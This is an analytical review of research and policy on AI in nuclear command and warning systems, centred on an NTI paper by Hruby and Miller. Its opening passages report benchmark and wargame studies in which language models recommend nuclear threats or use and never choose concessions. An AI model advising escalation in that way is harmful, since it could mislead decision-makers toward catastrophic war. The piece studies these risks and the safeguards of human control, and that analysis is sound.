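Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend in nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test, and came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options, and gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

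The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could receive opposite advice. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

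The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. In otherwise identical situations, models chose nuclear options in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. But a planner who used such a model to predict an opponent would adopt the model's assumptions about that opponent, perhaps without noticing.

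The format limits what these figures can show. The models answered one multiple-choice question at a time and could not ask for more information or negotiate. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers. No human experts answered the same questions, so we don't know whether they would have been more cautious or consistent than the models.

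A smaller experiment let crises unfold over many turns and produced much more violent results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. He reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. A model chose it in one, and in the other two a random accident built into the rules turned a lesser action into a full strike.

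Payne's experiment is better evidence that a model that avoids escalation in one situation can escalate in another than it is of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The game awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so escalating could help a model win. The 95 per cent figure also covers every move at or above tactical nuclear use on Payne's escalation ladder, which ranks threats of all-out attack above tactical use. Some of those games may therefore have involved threats without a nuclear explosion.

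### When the technology works

AI can also raise the risk of war even when it works as intended. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might see the attack as the start of a nuclear strike, even though AI had no role in nuclear command on either side.

Hruby and Miller describe a slower process in a one-page scenario titled "A Race Toward Instability?". Russia develops hypersonic missiles to evade American missile defences and preserve its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. These missiles also make early warning harder, so the United States considers new satellites to track them. One analyst suggested that 24 satellites would keep any missile in view of at least two sensors throughout the middle of its flight. The Pentagon was considering a network of dozens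 or hundreds. Such a network could produce more data than people could analyse in time, so AI would have to process it.

American leaders would then see the system as a way to recover the warning time they had lost to hypersonic missiles, and more time makes a hasty decision less likely. Russian leaders would see it as a threat, because a system that can predict a missile's path could also help an interceptor hit it. They would worry most about losing the few missiles that might survive an American first strike, since even a limited defence might stop those. Both sides could reach these conclusions while understanding the technology correctly, so a more accurate explanation of the system would not settle the dispute.

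Russia might respond with other weapons, such as its Poseidon nuclear torpedo. If the United States then built underwater sensors to find the torpedo, those sensors might one day find missile submarines too. On land, an imaging version of the satellite network might reveal mobile launchers before they fired. Hruby and Miller expect different sensors to do this work, but AI would make both kinds more useful.

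Prelaunch detection would alarm China and North Korea in particular, because they rely on mobile missiles to survive an attack. They might build more weapons, threaten to use them first, or adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. They might also try to hide their missiles, perhaps with what Hruby and Miller call "AI camouflage", which would deceive an algorithm more easily than a human analyst. Hruby and Miller also cite the strategist Paul Bracken's prediction that the hunt for mobile missiles will produce a new arms race.

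A false alarm could lead a state to start a war if it launches on warning instead of waiting for explosions before it retaliates. Even if American tracking software worked perfectly, it could push China towards launching on warning, and an error in China's own, newer warning system would then be catastrophic.

### What has happened since 2021

Parts of the scenario have come true. Russia had declared its Avangard hypersonic vehicle nuclear-capable before the paper appeared, and work on Poseidon has continued. In February 2024 the United States launched two prototype satellites meant to track hypersonic missiles precisely enough to guide interceptors, a combination Moscow would fear. The US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by mid-2024. It also reports that China is moving towards launch on warning.

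There is little public evidence that AI caused any of this. Russia designed its new weapons to defeat missile defences, and commercial satellite images showed large fields of new Chinese missile silos by the summer of 2021. The later steps, in which AI exposes mobile launchers or submarines, remain hypothetical in public sources. Hruby and Miller could cite only one unclassified news report of an American system for detecting launch preparations. Four years later, Lin and Shanahan both still wrote that an adversary might become able to find submarines with AI.

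AI may still have contributed to the fear, since governments also react to what they expect a rival to build. But American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons would have given Russia and China reason to worry even without AI. So far, the arms race in the scenario has advanced mainly through missiles, silos and satellites, and AI's role is still mostly predicted.

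## What did the study recommend, and what became of it?

Hruby and Miller recommend that US national security agencies prioritize research on safer AI for high-consequence uses, that every nuclear-armed state declare what it will and will not let machines do, and that governments hold talks on the subject, which could lead to standards, limits or bans. Governments have acted most visibly on the second recommendation.

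### Research and fail-safe design

Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI transparent enough for early warning did not yet exist, and neither did protocols for testing it. They recommended a framework for evaluating risk and research on explaining machine-learning results, preventing the manipulation of algorithms, learning from simulated data and dividing work between people and machines. Under their proposal, companies, universities and government laboratories would take part, and the United States would encourage open publication wherever this did not compromise national security.

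The case for openness is that a state is more likely to act responsibly if it understands how AI can fail. But a rival that learns how to make AI reliable can also build a better system for tracking missiles, which Hruby and Miller consider potentially destabilising. They expect joint research to avoid specific military applications. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a method for testing image recognition also works on pictures of missile launchers.

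The recommendation doesn't specify a responsible office, budget or deadline. A later proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, is more specific. It calls for a standard framework written by five bodies, including US Strategic Command and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Hruby led after finishing the paper. It also calls for stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. Its author apparently knew of no adequate public framework, though a classified one may exist.

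Hruby and Miller use the term "fail-safe" repeatedly without defining it. Engineers normally use it to mean that a device goes into a harmless state when it breaks, as a railway signal turns red when it loses power. A missile launcher is harmless if it doesn't launch. A warning system has no harmless state to go into, because staying silent could mean missing a real attack and sounding an alarm could start a war.

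Hruby and Miller's most concrete example is in an endnote, which quotes Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chair of NTI. Nunn urged all nuclear-armed states to review their weapons, command and warning systems for the risk of war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or cyberattack. He also wanted them to develop a way to destroy their own missiles after a mistaken launch, and pointed out that satellite launches already have such a safeguard.

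Nunn's second idea could limit the damage from an AI error that every earlier check had missed. If a president ordered a launch because software wrongly reported an attack, and learned of the error ten minutes later, officers could still destroy the missiles in flight. However, an enemy that obtained the codes could do the same during a real war, so a government already worried about its second strike would hesitate to install the device. The other side might also detect the launch and respond before the missiles were destroyed. Hruby and Miller discuss neither problem.

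Hruby and Miller cite three sources on fail-safe approaches to AI itself. Two are essays on preventing the worst outcomes of advanced AI, and the third is an article about a Google off switch from the entertainment site SYFY Wire. These sources were a weak basis for an engineering programme, which supports Hruby and Miller's view that the research had barely begun.

Congress adopted something close to Nunn's first idea in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, which required the secretary of defense to carry out a "nuclear fail-safe review" of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, an NTI report, that the Pentagon has completed the review. It is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered AI or in-flight destruction.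 Nunn made his proposal before Hruby and Miller cited it, so the review is not evidence that their paper had any influence.

Shaw and colleagues add a safeguard for AI, a "multi-model rule" under which several different models would vote on whether a warning was genuine. The vote could catch an error that only one model made, but not a flaw that the models shared.

### Declarations on human control

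Hruby and Miller offer three simple declarations that a nuclear-armed state could adopt:

- Humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- The state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems.
- AI decision-support systems within NC3 will always offer non-nuclear responses as well as nuclear ones.

The third recommendation is the most original, because it covers the advice leaders receive as well as who gives the order. It would be easy to satisfy on paper, though, since a list of nine nuclear strikes and one diplomatic protest would comply. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that polished briefings from a language model could narrow a president's thinking, because the president might assume that subordinates had already weighed the contents.

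Hruby and Miller favour declarations even for relatively safe uses such as cybersecurity. A rival that does not know what a new system does may assume something worse.

When Hruby and Miller wrote, there were few public commitments to human control of nuclear weapons. A 2012 US directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force used by autonomous weapons, but no public statement addressed automated control of nuclear weapons. Analysts nevertheless agreed that the United States would keep a human in the loop to make the final decision. For Russia, Hruby and Miller relied on the researcher Petr Topychkanov, who said that autonomy had never replaced the human in the loop there. He was an outside expert describing Russian practice, so his statement did not commit Moscow to continuing it. China had published no policy on human supervision of AI in nuclear weapons, which Hruby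 and Miller called "concerning".

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Strategic Command repeated that wording to Congress in 2025. The United States, Britain and France also submitted a joint document on human control during the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

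In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. This was a change for China, which had been silent in 2021, but the statement is narrower than the American pledge. It does not mention the information behind the decision, so a government could keep this promise while software alone judged whether an attack was under way.

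The latest understanding covers a broader subject but is vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said a human must be "involved" before any major military operation begins. In the published remarks, he did not mention nuclear weapons, define "major" or say whether the human must make the decision.

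Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, but that is a general principle, not a rule for armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, because both governments endorsed its specific wording.

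Russia, which has the best-known system for semi-automatic retaliation, was not a party to any of these statements.

### Where the American pledge came from

The 2022 pledge closely resembles the first model declaration, but the NTI paper may not have inspired it. Shaw and colleagues credit the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2021, five months before the NTI paper appeared, the commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

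Hruby and Miller cite the commission's report in the endnote to their first declaration, so the Pentagon's pledge most likely resembles the declaration because both drew on that report. In 2025 NTI credited the commission, although it had good reason to claim credit for its own paper. Hruby was a senior official in the Department of Energy when the Pentagon issued the pledge, but her position alone is not evidence that she influenced its wording.

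### What a human in the loop leaves open

Herbert Lin objects that a government can keep a "human in the loop" without giving that person much control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that a leader who sees only what an AI system reports is still formally in the loop. The leader makes the final decision, but the software has already determined what the decision is about. The first of Lin's five principles for using AI in this field is therefore "meaningful" human control over the decision-making process.

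Hruby and Miller doubt that a human in the loop will always catch the AI's errors, especially in early warning, where that person may not have time to reach an independent conclusion.

Hruby and Miller's first declaration does not reflect this analysis. It requires only that humans authorise nuclear use, which Lin's isolated leader would do. A stronger version would also require that leaders have a source of warning that does not pass through the same AI, and officers with the authority and time to challenge it. The 2022 American wording partly does this by requiring a person to take part in actions that inform the president, but that person might also see only the AI's report.

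The War on the Rocks proposal to set a threshold for the risk of accidental launch would address Lin's objection more directly, because a system with a badly informed human would score poorly. But the proposal would need failure data that nobody has, whereas a government can promise human control now.

### Banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons

Hruby and Miller also propose a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, earlier in the paper and separately from their three numbered recommendations. Their summary describes the ban as warranted "until the technology is better understood and proven", which makes it closer to a moratorium than a permanent prohibition. They would allow some semi-autonomous functions. No treaty has followed, but their second model declaration would let a state adopt the same limit without waiting for one.

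Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had suggested a rule narrower than a full ban. They would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear-armed weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. A full ban would forbid an uncrewed bomber that chooses its own route but obeys an order to turn back, while their rule might allow it. Both rules would forbid an autonomous torpedo that dived too deep to receive orders. Neither would cover an ordinary ballistic missile, although nobody can recall one after launch.

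Cox and Williams's test usefully focuses on the danger that matters most in a crisis: leaders change their minds and cannot stop the weapon. Its weakness is that a recall order needs a working radio link. An enemy would try to jam or imitate the signal, so the weapon's owner might lose the ability to recall it in war.

Hruby and Miller say that recallability may deserve consideration later, but that a full ban is prudent for now and "likely more verifiable". They don't explain why it would be easier to verify. One possible reason is that under a full ban, a weapon that chose its own target in a test would be a violation, and its owner could not reply that a recall order would have worked.

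Lin disputes the premise, arguing that no one can verify limits on military AI. For example, the 2021 plan barred the American B-21 bomber from flying nuclear missions without a crew, but an inspector could not tell by counting the aircraft whether that restriction still held. Even an inspector who read the software would have to trust that nobody would replace it the next day.

Lin has the stronger case on this point. A full ban may even be harder to check than a recall rule, because a state could demonstrate a recall link in a test flight but could hardly demonstrate that a weapon has no hidden ability to act alone. Shaw and colleagues are more hopeful about verification in general. They describe zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. A state might use them to show that its warheads were inside a declared area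 without disclosing their exact positions. Proving what a program would do in a war is much harder, and they do not claim that anyone can do it.

A ban that nobody can verify might still be worth having if states have little reason to cheat. That was roughly the case in 2021, when full autonomy promised modest benefits and the technology was immature. But Hruby and Miller warned that fully autonomous weapons could become more attractive if air and space defences improved substantially. In May 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield with interceptors in space. Shaw and colleagues note that Russian, Chinese and North Korean planners may respond by looking for other ways to threaten the country. One way would be a weapon that could find its own way around the shield, so states probably have a growing incentive to break an unverifiable ban.

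### International dialogue

Hruby and Miller's third recommendation was that experts and military officers discuss technical risks as well as the effects on stability. They endorsed Cox and Williams's idea of making emerging technology a standing topic for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Governments could begin with less sensitive subjects, such as guarding nuclear sites and detecting secret weapons programmes, then move on to common standards for testing AI and later to limits on its use.

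There was already some evidence that AI could help with detection. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies applied machine learning to more than 4 million publicly available records and found 50 new leads on possible illicit nuclear trade. Shaw and colleagues report that the method identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. Governments could cooperate on a tool like this without revealing anything about their nuclear command systems.

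The talks since then have mostly involved two countries instead of five. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the United States and China agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Such a channel could be useful if a third party faked signs of an attack, since each side could ask the other what it was seeing. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, and the published terms do not mention nuclear command.

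### Reception and NTI's later work

NTI announced the paper with a summary of its findings. No independent review or direct rebuttal has come to light, nor has any later study that cites the paper by name and adopts or disputes its ranking of uses. Lin, the War on the Rocks article and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal cover some of the same topics, but that overlap doesn't show that they were responding to the paper.

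Even NTI's November 2025 report does not cite the paper. For that report, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, including Hruby, whom they list by her former government post. Lin was also interviewed, so his agreement with parts of the report is not fully independent support. The report describes the range of the experts' answers rather than a consensus.

The 2021 paper examines what would happen if governments put AI into nuclear systems, while Shaw and colleagues are more concerned with how an adversary could use AI from outside, even if those systems contained none. For example, faked audio of a trusted adviser might mislead a president, leading to what some interviewees feared would be "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary could also use commercial data to identify the people who operate nuclear forces, then deceive, blackmail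 or distract many of them at once. One interviewee imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more.

For this reason, Shaw and colleagues call a human in the loop "just the first necessary step". They ask Congress to create a commission on nuclear security, modelled on the one that prompted the 2022 pledge, and to involve private technology companies much more in the work. They do not repeat the call for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons.
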